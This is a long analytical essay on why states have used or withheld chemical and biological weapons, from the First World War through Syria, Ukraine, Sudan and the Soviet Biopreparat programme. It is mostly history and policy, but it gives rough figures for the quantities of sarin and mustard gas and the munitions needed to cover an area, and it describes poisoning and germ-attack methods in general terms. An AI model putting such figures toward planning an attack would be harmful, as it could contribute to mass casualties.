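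Gas caused roughly a million casualties in the First World War, about 90,000 of them fatal. In *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson (1990) estimates that it caused only about 3 per cent of all casualties on the Western Front. Russian troops, who often had no protection, suffered about 425,000 of the gas casualties. Only Germany had mustard gas from the summer of 1917 until the last weeks of the war, but Meselson finds that this had no evident effect on the course of the fighting. The British official history concluded that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose".

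### Why the stockpiles stayed unused in the Second World War

Germany and the Allies each made tens of thousands of tonnes of gas during the Second World War, and each expected the other to use it, but neither used it on the battlefields of Europe. Churchill in 1942 and Roosevelt in 1943 publicly promised retaliation in kind. Meselson points out that they were threatening massive attacks on or near population centres, not just on troops. Allied bombers could reach most German cities by then, so German leaders had good reason to take the threat seriously.

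Germany also had tabun, a nerve agent much deadlier than any gas the Allies had, and kept it secret until the surrender. German leaders do not seem to have realised how large their advantage was. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist at the company IG Farben, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. Ambros was wrong, but believing him could still have deterred Hitler from using tabun.

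Meselson thinks that fear of retaliation does not adequately explain why gas was withheld, because military staffs rarely recommended using it. In 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London, Churchill asked his planners whether gas would help against the launching sites. They answered that gas was unlikely to do more than high explosive. Hermann Ochsner, who had commanded Germany's chemical troops, told British interrogators after the war that Germany had not considered gas a useful weapon compared with its other munitions. But Churchill's planners also advised against gas because they expected it to bring German retaliation and turn French civilians against the Allies.

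Devereaux takes a similar view in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* He finds it hard to believe that Stalin, with German troops close to Moscow in 1941, would have held back a weapon that could win the war. This is a fair reason to doubt that morals restrained Stalin, but a weaker reason to rule out fear of retaliation. A leader in his position could still worry that a gas war would make things worse, particularly if the enemy controlled the air.

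British plans from 1940 suggest that leaders would have used gas if they had thought it would work. After the retreat from Dunkirk, British generals prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops as they landed on the beaches, even if Germany had not used gas first. Invading troops crowded onto a beach are an unusually good target. In 1944 the American general Omar Bradley worried that the Germans would use gas against the Normandy landings, and he later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach could have lost the Allies their foothold in Normandy.

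The Pacific war is a harder case for the retaliation theory. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that the United States faced no threat of retaliation from Japan, and that gas would have been enormously effective against soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. They conclude that deterrence cannot explain why the Americans used flamethrowers instead. But until Germany surrendered in May 1945, using gas in the Pacific might have started a gas war in Europe, with London as a target. After the surrender, George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff, raised the possibility of using gas on Japanese strongpoints. The war ended about three months later, so nobody knows whether the restraint would have lasted.

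### Military habits

Between the two world wars, governments tried to restrict poison gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, and the bombing of civilians. *Which norms matter?* (Legro, 1997) compares all three. In the Second World War, the warring powers remained restrained in using gas but soon abandoned restraint at sea and in the air, where bombers killed hundreds of thousands of people in cities.

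The clarity of the rules does not explain the difference. A 1936 protocol, which Germany accepted, clearly barred submarines from sinking merchant ships before putting the crews in a place of safety. It failed within months of the outbreak of the Second World War. The Geneva Protocol on gas was not obviously stronger, since it let governments keep stockpiles and many had reserved the right to retaliate.

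Fear of retaliation is also a poor explanation for why gas was withheld in the Second World War. Britain depended on imported food, and London was within easy reach of German bombers, so Britain had as much to fear from submarines and bombs as from gas. If fear alone were enough, it should have restrained the use of all three, not just gas.

Legro explains the difference by the culture of the armed services, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight. These beliefs determine what officers train for, which plans they write and what they tell political leaders in a crisis. The Royal Air Force had organised itself around bombing, and German submarine officers around attacking merchant ships. The British and German armies tended to see gas as a relic of trench warfare and left it to specialists. When political leaders considered breaking the rules, they found officers eager to bomb and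 sink ships but few who wanted to start a gas war.

Culture explains why leaders found gas so unattractive when they considered it, which the other theories do not. But its influence is hard to separate from that of gas's low military utility. Officers may have neglected gas because they had learned in the last war that it did not work very well. Culture is a separate explanation only where gas would have helped and officers still failed to prepare for it. Germany's failure to use gas on the Normandy beaches may be an example, but Germany had also lost control of the air there and could expect the Allies to use gas on its cities.

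### How gas became special

The retaliation theory tends to leave unexplained why leaders dreaded retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs, which could be just as horrible. Price and Tannenwald argue that decades of treaties and speeches had set gas apart, and that this had little to do with its chemistry.

The ban on poison gas began almost by accident, when delegates at The Hague in 1899 accepted it partly because no gas shells existed and they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies and army gas departments in the United States and Britain campaigned for tariffs and budgets by exaggerating what gas could do to cities. Their opponents repeated the same exaggerations to demand a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles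 Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its use. The treaty never came into force, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Each new agreement seemed modest because it only repeated the last one.

Price and Tannenwald argue that moral and legal opposition to gas mattered in 1939–45 even if nobody in a war cabinet mentioned it, because it had kept gas from becoming a normal part of armies and so left them unprepared to use it when the war came. They therefore blame the ban for some of the neglect that Legro blames on military culture. Their claim is hard to check because it depends on a guess about what armies would have done without the ban, but none of the major studies they review dismisses the norm as irrelevant.

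Some officials also treated the norm against gas as applying only between civilised nations. In 1919 Churchill, then war secretary, wrote that he was strongly in favour of using poison gas against "uncivilised tribes", though he had mostly non-lethal gases in mind. In the 1930s Italy called Ethiopia unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Tariq Aziz, the Iraqi foreign minister, defended Iraq's use of gas in 1988 by telling Europeans that they lived on a civilised and peaceful continent. Their norm was closer to a code of conduct among equals than to a belief that gas is wrong in itself, which would protect Ethiopians as much as Belgians.

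Price also relies on the behaviour of governments that break the rule. Germany in 1915 openly argued that gas was no crueller than shrapnel. Italy and Iraq did not defend gas as humane, and Iraq did not admit using it until the last year of its war with Iran. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, makes the same point about Syria, where both sides denied responsibility for the attack on Ghouta. He thinks the denials and the international outcry strengthened the taboo. The denials show that governments expect consequences if they are caught, but a government can hide a crime without believing it is wrong. T. V. Paul's theory of a reputational tradition, developed for nuclear weapons, would also predict such denials.

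### Masks are cheap

The main alternative explanation is that gas is a poor weapon against a modern army. Meselson's first argument for this is the amount of gas required. To cause heavy casualties among unprotected people across one square kilometre of open ground, an attacker needs about one ton of sarin or five tons of mustard gas. Delivering that much sarin takes roughly 300 heavy artillery shells or seven 500-pound bombs, and the weather and terrain can change the amount needed by a factor of ten or more.

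Meselson accepts that gas can match or beat the same weight of high explosive against unprotected soldiers. It can do much better against men in foxholes, because it flows into the holes. But if the soldiers have masks, gas is less effective than explosive. A mask worn with a suit, gloves and overboots gives almost complete protection against every known agent, and no comparable protection exists against blast or shrapnel.

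Protective equipment is also cheap. At the prices Devereaux gives, a gas mask and suit together cost less than a soldier's rifle (about $700). They make an enemy's expensive stockpile of gas nearly useless.

Gas can slow an army down by forcing soldiers to wear protective equipment. Meselson reports that an American protective suit affects the body about as much as a 10°F rise in air temperature, so soldiers working hard in hot weather must rest often or risk collapse. In cool-weather field exercises, the equipment had little effect on trained units. A large computer study for the Pentagon in 1975 predicted severe losses of effectiveness, but according to its own report, no troop tests or field experiments supported the prediction.

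Devereaux also explains which armies should still want gas. He divides armies into those that can manoeuvre quickly under well-trained junior officers and those that lack the equipment, training or trust in their officers to do so. The second kind often ends up in sieges and trench warfare against opponents who cannot afford masks. American, British and Iraqi troops took less than two months to clear the Iraqi city of Fallujah in 2004, whereas the fighting in the Syrian city of Aleppo lasted four years. Gas is useful to the second kind of army because its alternatives are so bad. The Syrian government's alternative was barrels full of explosives and scrap metal rather than guided bombs.

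Devereaux argues that if morality were driving governments' decisions about which weapons to ban, they would not be so selective. The United States, Russia and China have refused to join the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, which their armies expect to need, but all three joined the ban on chemical weapons. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2023.

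Vietnam is the hardest case for this argument to explain. American forces used large amounts of CS, a strong tear gas, together with ordinary munitions against enemies who at first had no masks. Meselson calls CS a force multiplier because it could drive people out of bunkers and tunnels, where bombs and bullets could then reach them. The Americans had therefore found a military use for gas against soldiers who could not retaliate with it. They also had large stocks of the nerve agents sarin and VX, and did not join the Geneva Protocol until 1975. Yet they went on to lose the war without using lethal gas.

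The simplest explanation for American restraint in Vietnam is that leaders distinguished irritants from lethal gas and did not want to use the latter, which is some of the best evidence for Price's theory. A defender of the utility argument could argue that CS and high explosive together were already sufficient, or that the Soviet Union might have supplied North Vietnam with gas. Both are possible. But Price and Tannenwald also deny that soldiers ever settled the question of utility, since armed forces have often judged gas favourably.

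### Where armies did use it

The table lists the main wars since 1918 in which governments used chemical weapons. Most of the casualty figures come from the Carnegie Council. The estimate of Iranian losses comes from a declassified 1991 CIA report, cited in a U.S. Army War College monograph by Robert Bunker (2019).

| War | User | Reported casualties from chemical weapons | Could the victims reply in kind? |
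|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy | 15,000 (Soviet estimate) | No |
| China, 1937–45 | Japan | At least 2,000 killed and 35,000 injured | No |
| Yemen, 1963–67 | Egypt | No reliable total | No |
| Rhodesia, 1970s | Rhodesian government | No reliable total | No |
| Iran–Iraq war, 1983–88 | Iraq | More than 50,000 Iranians | Not at first |
| Halabja, 1988 | Iraq, against Kurds | Up to 5,000 killed and 10,000 injured | No |
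| Syria, from 2012 | Mainly the Syrian government | More than 1,000 killed at Ghouta alone | No |

Iran is the only partial exception in the last column. Bunker writes that Iranian forces retaliated with several gases at the end of the war, though this remains disputed. Either way, Iraq had been using gas for years before it faced the risk of retaliation in kind.

Meselson notes that in every conflict he reviewed from the years 1918 to 1990, the forces attacked with gas had no masks at first. Many Ethiopian soldiers and civilians did not wear shoes, which made mustard gas on the ground especially cruel. He still doubts that gas did much to decide these wars. In the Iran-Iraq War, gas casualties were a very small share of Iranian battle losses, and he thinks Iraq achieved a stalemate mainly because it had far more tanks, aircraft and money.

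Rhodesia shows how little a government may need to wage chemical warfare. Its white-minority regime was under international sanctions and losing ground to a much larger guerrilla movement. *Long Ignored* (Cross, 2017) describes a small, secret programme that used common farm and industrial chemicals and employed relative novices. Its agents poisoned clothing, food and drink intended for the guerrillas. If the Rhodesian sources are right, the poison sometimes killed more guerrillas than the army did, because the army had trouble finding them. Cross, a former CIA analyst, found no evidence that the authorities even discussed how other countries might react.

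Cross concludes from Rhodesia and Syria that governments drop the rule against gas when their survival is at stake. Chris Quillen, whom Cross cites, draws a more hopeful lesson from the Arab cases, because governments that use gas only as a last resort must feel some reluctance. Neither account fits Italy or Japan, which were attacking weaker countries and whose regimes were not at risk of falling.

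In Syria, foreign threats seem to have limited the scale of the attacks without ending them. After the 2013 attack on Ghouta, President Obama threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender the stocks it declared. It then turned largely to chlorine, which it could legally own for industrial purposes but not use as a weapon. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed 83 people, according to the Carnegie Council. The United States fired cruise missiles at the airfield it believed the aircraft had come from. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force. No attack after 2013 killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta.

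The jihadist group Islamic State is an exception to the pattern because it used gas against forces that could hit back hard. In September 2016, a mustard shell landed at an Iraqi air base housing hundreds of American troops but injured no one. In April 2017, 25 Iraqi soldiers needed treatment after another mustard attack, in Mosul. Bunker finds that the group used chemical weapons as soon as it could make them. Coalition forces were already trying to kill the group's leaders, so using gas put them at little additional risk.

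### Iraq in 1991

Iraq's 1991 war with the American-led coalition comes close to a natural experiment. Saddam Hussein had gassed Iranians and Kurds as recently as 1988. In 1991 he still had chemical weapons and had loaded biological agents into missile warheads, but he used neither against the coalition. He had used gas too recently for a moral objection to it to explain his restraint.

Many American officials concluded that nuclear threats had deterred Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. Sagan (2000) reports in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* that President Bush had privately decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons. Bush kept this secret and wrote to Saddam on 9 January 1991 that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for certain acts. His secretary of state, James Baker, then told Iraq's foreign minister,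 Tariq Aziz, that the United States would remove the regime if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Baker deliberately left the impression that nuclear retaliation was also possible.

Iraqi officials later said that the American threat had deterred Iraq from using gas. Wafic al-Samarrai, the head of military intelligence, recalled telling Saddam that the Americans would answer gas with nuclear weapons. Sagan judges the evidence inconclusive for three reasons. First, Iraq had an interest in presenting itself as a victim of nuclear threats. Second, Saddam had a domestic reason to say that he had spared his people a nuclear attack, rather than admit that he had feared for his own position. Third, Bush's letter had also forbidden terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq did both.

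His second reason supports the theory of leader exposure. If Saddam feared for his own position, the threat to remove him may have worked where a threat to ordinary Iraqis would not have. The oil fires fit this explanation better than the nuclear one. According to his memoirs, Baker threatened to overthrow the regime if it used chemical or biological weapons, so Saddam could have thought the fires were a smaller risk. But the coalition's soldiers had masks and suits, and their aircraft controlled the sky, so Saddam would have had little to gain from gas even if nobody had threatened him.

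Sagan's larger worry is that such threats might make the use of gas less likely but nuclear war more likely. A president who hints at nuclear retaliation puts his reputation at stake, and may feel forced to follow through if the enemy uses gas anyway. Because Bush's advisers have since revealed that he was bluffing, future presidents may have to make more explicit threats, which would be harder to back away from.

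### Ukraine and Sudan

Governments have made many allegations about chemical weapons in Russia's war against Ukraine, but the OPCW has confirmed less than they allege. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, its experts found the tear gas CS in samples from Ukrainian front-line positions. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use CS on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The missions had no mandate to identify who had used it.

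In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, as well as tear gas. German and Dutch intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russian use of chloropicrin had become common. The Dutch defence minister attributed at least three deaths to chemical weapons, and Ukraine had counted about 9,000 chemical attacks by then. Russia denies the accusations and accuses Ukraine of using chemical weapons.

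If the accusations are right, Russia is using irritants much as the United States used CS in Vietnam, to force soldiers out of cover and into ordinary fire. This is some evidence that gas is still useful to modern armies, at least on a front that barely moves. But Ukraine has not reported mass attacks with nerve agents. Russia can evidently make them, since the British government says Russian operatives used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. Fear of retaliation in kind cannot explain Russia's restraint, because Ukraine has no known chemical weapons. Russia may be holding back because Ukrainian soldiers have masks and because a nerve agent attack could bring a stronger Western response.

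One Russian commander did face personal consequences. In December 2024 Ukraine's security service charged General Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's chemical defence troops, with ordering the use of banned chemical weapons. A day later a bomb hidden in a scooter killed him outside a Moscow apartment building, and Ukrainian officials told reporters their service was responsible. Seven months later, Germany and the Netherlands accused Russia of intensifying its use of chemical weapons.

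The public evidence from Sudan is thinner. The United States announced in May 2025 that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. It imposed sanctions but did not say where the attacks took place or which chemical was used. Unnamed American officials had told the *New York Times* that it was chlorine. The broadcaster France 24 later examined footage of chlorine barrels near an oil refinery north of Khartoum that the army was trying to recapture in September 2024. Sudan denies the charge. The American finding does not have the standing of an OPCW investigation.

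### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Historians find it hard to tell whether gas was withheld for fear of retaliation or because it works poorly against protected troops. A country rich enough to protect its soldiers can normally make chemical weapons or has an ally that will respond on its behalf, while a poor country or a rebel group usually has neither protection nor a way to retaliate. Separating the two explanations would require wars in which the victims had only one of these. Ukraine comes closest because it has masks but no chemical weapons, and Russia's reported preference for irritants over nerve agents there suggests that protection matters even without a threat of retaliation in kind. However, this is only one case, and attention from Western governments may also have influenced Russia's choice.

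There is clearly no taboo on gas strong enough to stop leaders in all circumstances. A weaker taboo may explain why governments deny using gas, and why the Americans went no further than tear gas in Vietnam. The difficulty of making gas explains almost nothing about why states withheld it, since several that did had thousands of tonnes in storage.

There is also little sign that leaders feared the gas itself. The attackers in the table mostly used aircraft, artillery or poisoned supplies against people some distance from their own troops, and much further from their capitals. After 1915, armies had largely solved the problem seen at Loos, where British gas blew back on British troops.

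## Are biological weapons unused because they cannot be controlled?

Fear of disease spreading back to its user explains only part of why biological weapons have stayed unused. That explanation should be strongest for contagious agents, which can infect the country that released them even if the victims cannot retaliate. But many of the weapons that states built do not spread from person to person, and governments left those unused too. The Soviet Union also spent decades preparing contagious weapons despite the danger.

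### Japan's attacks in China

According to Glenn Cross and Seth Carus in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?* (2025), Japan carried out the only large-scale biological attacks of modern times. Cross is a former CIA analyst who studied Rhodesia's poisoning programme, and Carus has written a history of state biological weapons programmes since 1915.

An army doctor, Ishii Shiro, ran the Japanese programme from occupied Manchuria, where his Unit 731 killed thousands of prisoners in experiments. In October 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the port of Ningbo, and about a hundred people died. Japan carried out another plague attack at Changde, further inland, in November 1941.

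Japan's biological weapons reportedly infected its own troops in 1942. After American bombers raided Tokyo that April and flew on towards airfields in eastern China, the Japanese army swept through Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces to destroy the airfields. Ishii's men contaminated wells and food there with cholera and other diseases. Japanese soldiers are then said to have entered a contaminated area, where more than 10,000 fell ill and over 1,700 died, mostly of cholera.

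Those figures come from a single Japanese prisoner questioned by American interrogators later in the war. He said he had seen the death toll at a headquarters in Nanjing, and he thought the true number was higher because officers usually lowered embarrassing figures. No one has found the records he described, and the army burned much of its biological warfare paperwork in 1945. Cholera and dysentery were also common among soldiers in China, so natural outbreaks may account for some of the cases. The evidence for the attacks on the Chinese is much stronger. It includes Chinese medical reports and testimony from former members of Unit 731, and a Tokyo court accepted in 2002 that the attacks had happened.

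Even if the prisoner was right, the research continued after the accident, though Ishii lost command of Unit 731 that summer. In March 1945 General Umezu Yoshijiro, chief of the army general staff, reportedly cancelled a plan to spread plague on the American west coast, saying it would turn a war between two countries into an endless war between humanity and bacteria. His reasoning fits the argument about control unusually well, but this story also has only one source, a former officer who spoke to a Japanese newspaper in 1977. Umezu had other reasons to hesitate, since the officer said he also worried about Japan's reputation, and American bombers were by then burning Japanese cities.

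Japan therefore used an uncontrollable weapon against an enemy that had no similar weapon. The leaders in Tokyo were far from the epidemics, and on their own side it was ordinary soldiers who risked infection.

### What the Americans and the Soviets chose

The American programme began during the Second World War. Officials justified it with poor intelligence about German biological weapons, but Cross and Carus think it was also largely due to scientific advisers who saw disease as a promising new form of warfare. Hitler had forbidden offensive biological work, though the SS pursued some despite his orders.

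The United States mostly chose agents that do not pass from person to person, such as anthrax and tularaemia. Planners wanted to limit the effects roughly to the area covered by the cloud of released agent. Of the ten agents it adopted for use against people, four would normally make their victims ill without killing them. If the argument is right, we would expect a government that wanted biological weapons to try to make them controllable, as the United States did.

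The difficulty of controlling biological weapons does not explain why they stayed unused in later wars. The United States had usable biological weapons by the 1950s and fought in Korea and Vietnam against enemies who had none. China and North Korea accused it of germ warfare in 1952, but Soviet documents that emerged in 1998 describe the evidence as faked. Biological weapons may have come closest to use during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when, the scholar Jeanne Guillemin reports, crews loaded aircraft with an incapacitating virus without authorisation. If leaders had held back mainly because the weapons could spread disease to their own side, they should have been much readier to use non-contagious agents than contagious ones, and there is little sign that they were.

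Soviet scientists also worked on contagious diseases, including plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the military kept large stocks of smallpox virus and meant to deliver it to American cities by missile. Historians cannot confirm everything he said, but the programme was certainly enormous. Cross and Carus report that it lasted more than sixty years and employed tens of thousands of people, whereas most countries' programmes had fewer than a hundred staff.

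Smallpox spreads easily between people, so a leader who feared it would spread back to his own country should not have wanted it as a weapon. Soviet planners may have counted on distance and vaccination to protect their own people. They also seem to have had all-out war in mind, when American nuclear weapons would already have been falling on Soviet cities. A leader in that position would have little more to fear from an epidemic that might arrive months later. The danger of spread may therefore restrain leaders least in all-out war, when they would be most likely to use such a weapon.

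It is unclear how firm these plans were. Cross and Carus point out that information about Soviet doctrine is so sparse that historians doubt whether the armed forces ever worked out how to use biological weapons on a battlefield. The Soviet case therefore counts against the claim that governments avoid *building* weapons that could harm their own side, but it doesn't show whether a Soviet leader would have ordered their use.

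Biological weapons have also harmed the countries that made them, even when nobody ordered an attack. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Meselson later led a team that traced the victims to a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The anthrax did not spread beyond the people who inhaled it, but smallpox is contagious. In 1971 a smallpox outbreak in the Soviet port of Aralsk infected ten people and killed three before mass vaccination and quarantine stopped it. A former Soviet general attributed it to a weapons test on a nearby island, though other researchers think a natural source is possible. Workers and nearby residents bore the risk in both places, while the officials who had approved the programme were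 safe in Moscow.

### Nixon gives up the germs

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and do only defensive research. He added toxins to the ban three months later. He publicly justified the decision by saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics.

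That was a fair description of smallpox, but not of most of the American arsenal. Nixon was blunter in private, where his speechwriter William Safire recorded him saying that the United States would never use the germs, so they were no good as a deterrent, and "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The United States could already threaten mass death in return with its thousands of nuclear warheads, and that threat was more reliable. Britain and France also gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones.

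While the government was reviewing its policy, Meselson, who knew Kissinger from Harvard, also told him that biological weapons might be cheap enough for much poorer countries to acquire, and that American research would show them how. Unlike most countries, the United States could afford nuclear weapons, so it had an interest in keeping mass killing expensive. This argument doesn't depend on the risk of American leaders catching a disease. It is close to Tierney's explanation of why the United States defends the taboo on weapons of mass destruction in general.

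The public was also angry. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial. Critics attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Congress held hearings. Because the war was unpopular, Nixon had good reason to want an arms control measure he could announce.

But most of this anger was about chemicals. Nixon kept the nerve gas, promising only not to use lethal chemicals first, and he kept tear gas and herbicides, which the army was using. He gave up the biological weapons, which his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, thought least useful, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them. This suggests that their limited military use mattered more than the danger of epidemics. Nixon also kept his nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would have done far more harm to Americans than anything in the biological arsenal.

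### The Soviet Union signs and expands

The Geneva Protocol had left states free to stockpile biological weapons, and many said they needed them to deter others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, describes this gap as one reason for the Biological Weapons Convention (NTI, 2025). The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It had 189 member states by December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

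The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme. It set up a network of supposedly civilian institutes, known as Biopreparat, to do much of the work. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. Cross and Carus put more emphasis on internal politics, bureaucracy and fear of rivals. They find that scientists often persuaded governments to start programmes with only a vague idea of the military purpose, and that the people running the programmes looked for one afterwards.

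This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a leader carefully compares dangers and benefits. Cross and Carus cannot tell, for example, whether Mussolini knew about Italy's biological programme when it began. A leader's fear of disease can restrain only the decisions that reach the leader. A decision to attack would probably reach the leader, but a decision to start a small laboratory might not.

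Western governments missed most of the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme until one of its scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Cross and Carus report that a former director of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point says Western agencies also failed to identify the programmes of Iraq, South Africa, Chile and Rhodesia.

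The convention does little to help, because it still has no inspectors. An attempt to add verification failed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, according to *80 questions for UK biological security*. Members set up a working group in 2022 that is still discussing verification. Its ninth session, which CBW Events (2026) lists for August 2026, again had compliance and verification in its remit.

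### Who has programmes now

In April 2025, the US State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes and that Iran still intends to develop agents for offensive use. It expressed concern about some Chinese research but did not say that China has such a programme. It said North Korea has had a biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). An earlier department report, covering 2002 and 2003, named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. The six also included Cuba and Syria.

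These numbers are small by historical standards. Cross and Carus count about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900, and at most ten at the same time, in the late 1970s. The Combating Terrorism Center, citing earlier work by Carus, gives a maximum of eight. Either way, programmes spread far less widely than people once feared.

The trend is only as reliable as the intelligence behind it. American officials overestimated Germany's biological weapons in the Second World War and seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's. In 2003, American officials claimed that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, but inspectors found none after the invasion. Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small secret programmes, because the research looks almost the same as ordinary civilian science. A low count could therefore mean either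 that few states want biological weapons or that the ones that do have learned to hide them.

Russia, in turn, has claimed since 2022 that the United States paid for laboratories in Ukraine to develop components of biological weapons, which Ukraine denies. The Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an inquiry in November 2022. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, released material in June 2026 on about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. But countries study pathogens to diagnose and treat disease, so such research is not evidence of a weapons programme. Without inspections, neither side can easily prove that it has no biological weapons programme.

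### Skill, secrecy and usefulness

Georgia Ray begins *The Germy Paradox*, a Eukaryote Writes Blog series on state biological weapons programmes, by asking where the weapons are if they are as cheap and deadly as people fear. Ray looks for the answer in the difficulty of making them, a taboo, and the influence of nuclear weapons.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has made the best-known case that biological weapons are unused because they are hard to develop. Her *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that published science and equipment are not enough, because much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Teams that have worked together for years hold this knowledge. A government cannot simply buy it, and poor management can destroy it. Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because scientists who may not talk to one another cannot learn from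 one another's mistakes.

The record supports her claim that few countries had effective arsenals. Cross and Carus find that only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale. Most other countries with programs never had an effective weapon. Cross and Carus also cite Brent and McKelvey, who argue that analysts exaggerate how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives now that people can ask AI systems for help. Whether or not they are right, a lack of skill cannot explain why the Soviet Union and the United States did not use the weapons they had made.

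Nuclear weapons are a better explanation for those two countries. Ray notes that states often said they would use biological weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear or biological attack, and that they rarely developed clear plans for using them in war. A nuclear power that wants weapons only for retaliation already has better ones. This was Nixon's view, and it would explain why American biological weapons remained secondary. For countries without nuclear weapons, the skill barrier is a more convincing explanation.

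The biosecurity specialists Abi Olvera interviewed emphasise that biological agents make bad weapons. Olvera writes in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that nobody can time or aim a virus, and that a campaign to vaccinate the attacker's own people is hard to hide. Attackers who want a particular result usually do better with bombs, guns, chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

"Control" in this list covers two separate problems. The first is that an attacker cannot tell when an enemy army will fall ill or how many of its soldiers will, which makes the weapon less useful militarily even if the disease stays on the enemy's side of the border. This problem affects anthrax as well as smallpox. The second is that the disease may come back and expose the attacker's own leaders. Vaccination could reduce that risk, but the attacker would lose the advantage of surprise. A ruler might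 preserve surprise by quietly vaccinating only the army and the government, since armies vaccinate soldiers routinely, and leaving everyone else at risk. The difficulty of hiding a vaccination campaign is therefore a stronger restraint on a government that cares about its civilians than on one that does not.

Cross and Carus also think low utility is the main explanation, well ahead of any taboo. They argue that states would have used biological weapons in war if they had been useful. This reasoning is partly circular, since a strong taboo could also explain the lack of use. Their better argument is that the norms against biological weapons have been increasingly challenged in recent years, but the number of known programmes has not risen. If the norms were the main restraint, one would expect more programmes. But the norms may not have weakened very much, and new programmes would be secret.

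Norms also seem to matter to some extent. Only Egypt and the United States have ever publicly disclosed biological weapons while they still had them, and Cross and Carus accept that other countries' secrecy shows the influence of international rules. A simple moral objection to killing civilians is a less plausible explanation, since the governments with the largest biological programmes were also planning to destroy whole cities with nuclear weapons. The aversion to poison that Tucker sees behind the taboo on gas may be a better explanation, if it extends to disease.

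NTI notes that there is much less rigorous work on discouraging states from developing biological weapons than on nuclear deterrence. This is one reason the disagreement remains unresolved. Another is that states kept their decisions secret, so historians usually have to infer what leaders thought from what their laboratories made.

### Could new science make them controllable?

If leaders avoid biological weapons because they cannot control them, a more controllable agent would weaken that restraint. Some military writers have hoped for one. Guo Jiwei, a Chinese colonel, wrote in 2005 of agents that would "attack only key enemies without harming ordinary people". Zhang Shibo, a retired president of China's National Defense University, suggested in 2017 that attacks on particular ethnic groups might become possible. According to *The Technologies and International Politics of Genetic Warfare*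 (2021), Vladimir Putin predicted in 2012 that new weapons based on genetics and other sciences would be as effective as nuclear weapons but "more 'acceptable'" politically and militarily.

The Chinese examples come from Mauroni and Cross (2025), *Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?* They argue that American planners still imagine Cold War attacks with clouds of germs over wide areas, while China could make limited use of newer agents during an invasion of Taiwan. Deterrence might well fail against such an attack, because an American threat of nuclear retaliation would be hard to believe if the attack had not killed many Americans, and China could answer with nuclear weapons. They compare this limited use with Russia's use of irritant gas in Ukraine, which has brought some battlefield gains without provoking a large response.

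The evidence that China is preparing such weapons is weak. Mauroni and Cross say there is little reliable public information about any offensive programme. A 2020 Chinese military textbook mentions new biological weapons and ethnic genetic attacks, but the passage is about national security and also lists epidemics and natural disasters, so it may be at least partly a list of dangers to China. Mauroni and Cross are also concerned that Chinese officers seem to have stopped publishing on the subject. The work might now be secret, but it is equally possible that COVID-19 made the subject embarrassing.

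Ethnic targeting has a more basic problem, which is that most human genetic variation occurs within populations, and very few variants are found in everyone in one population and no one in another. A weapon that relied on genetic differences between populations would miss many of its intended victims and infect many other people, probably including some on the attacker's side. It would make no sense against the islanders in the Taiwan scenario, because most people on both sides of the strait are Han Chinese. A living agent can also mutate as it spreads, so its makers could not be sure that any built-in limit would last. Olvera thinks targeted agents could make biological weapons more attractive to some attackers, but adds "if ever feasible".

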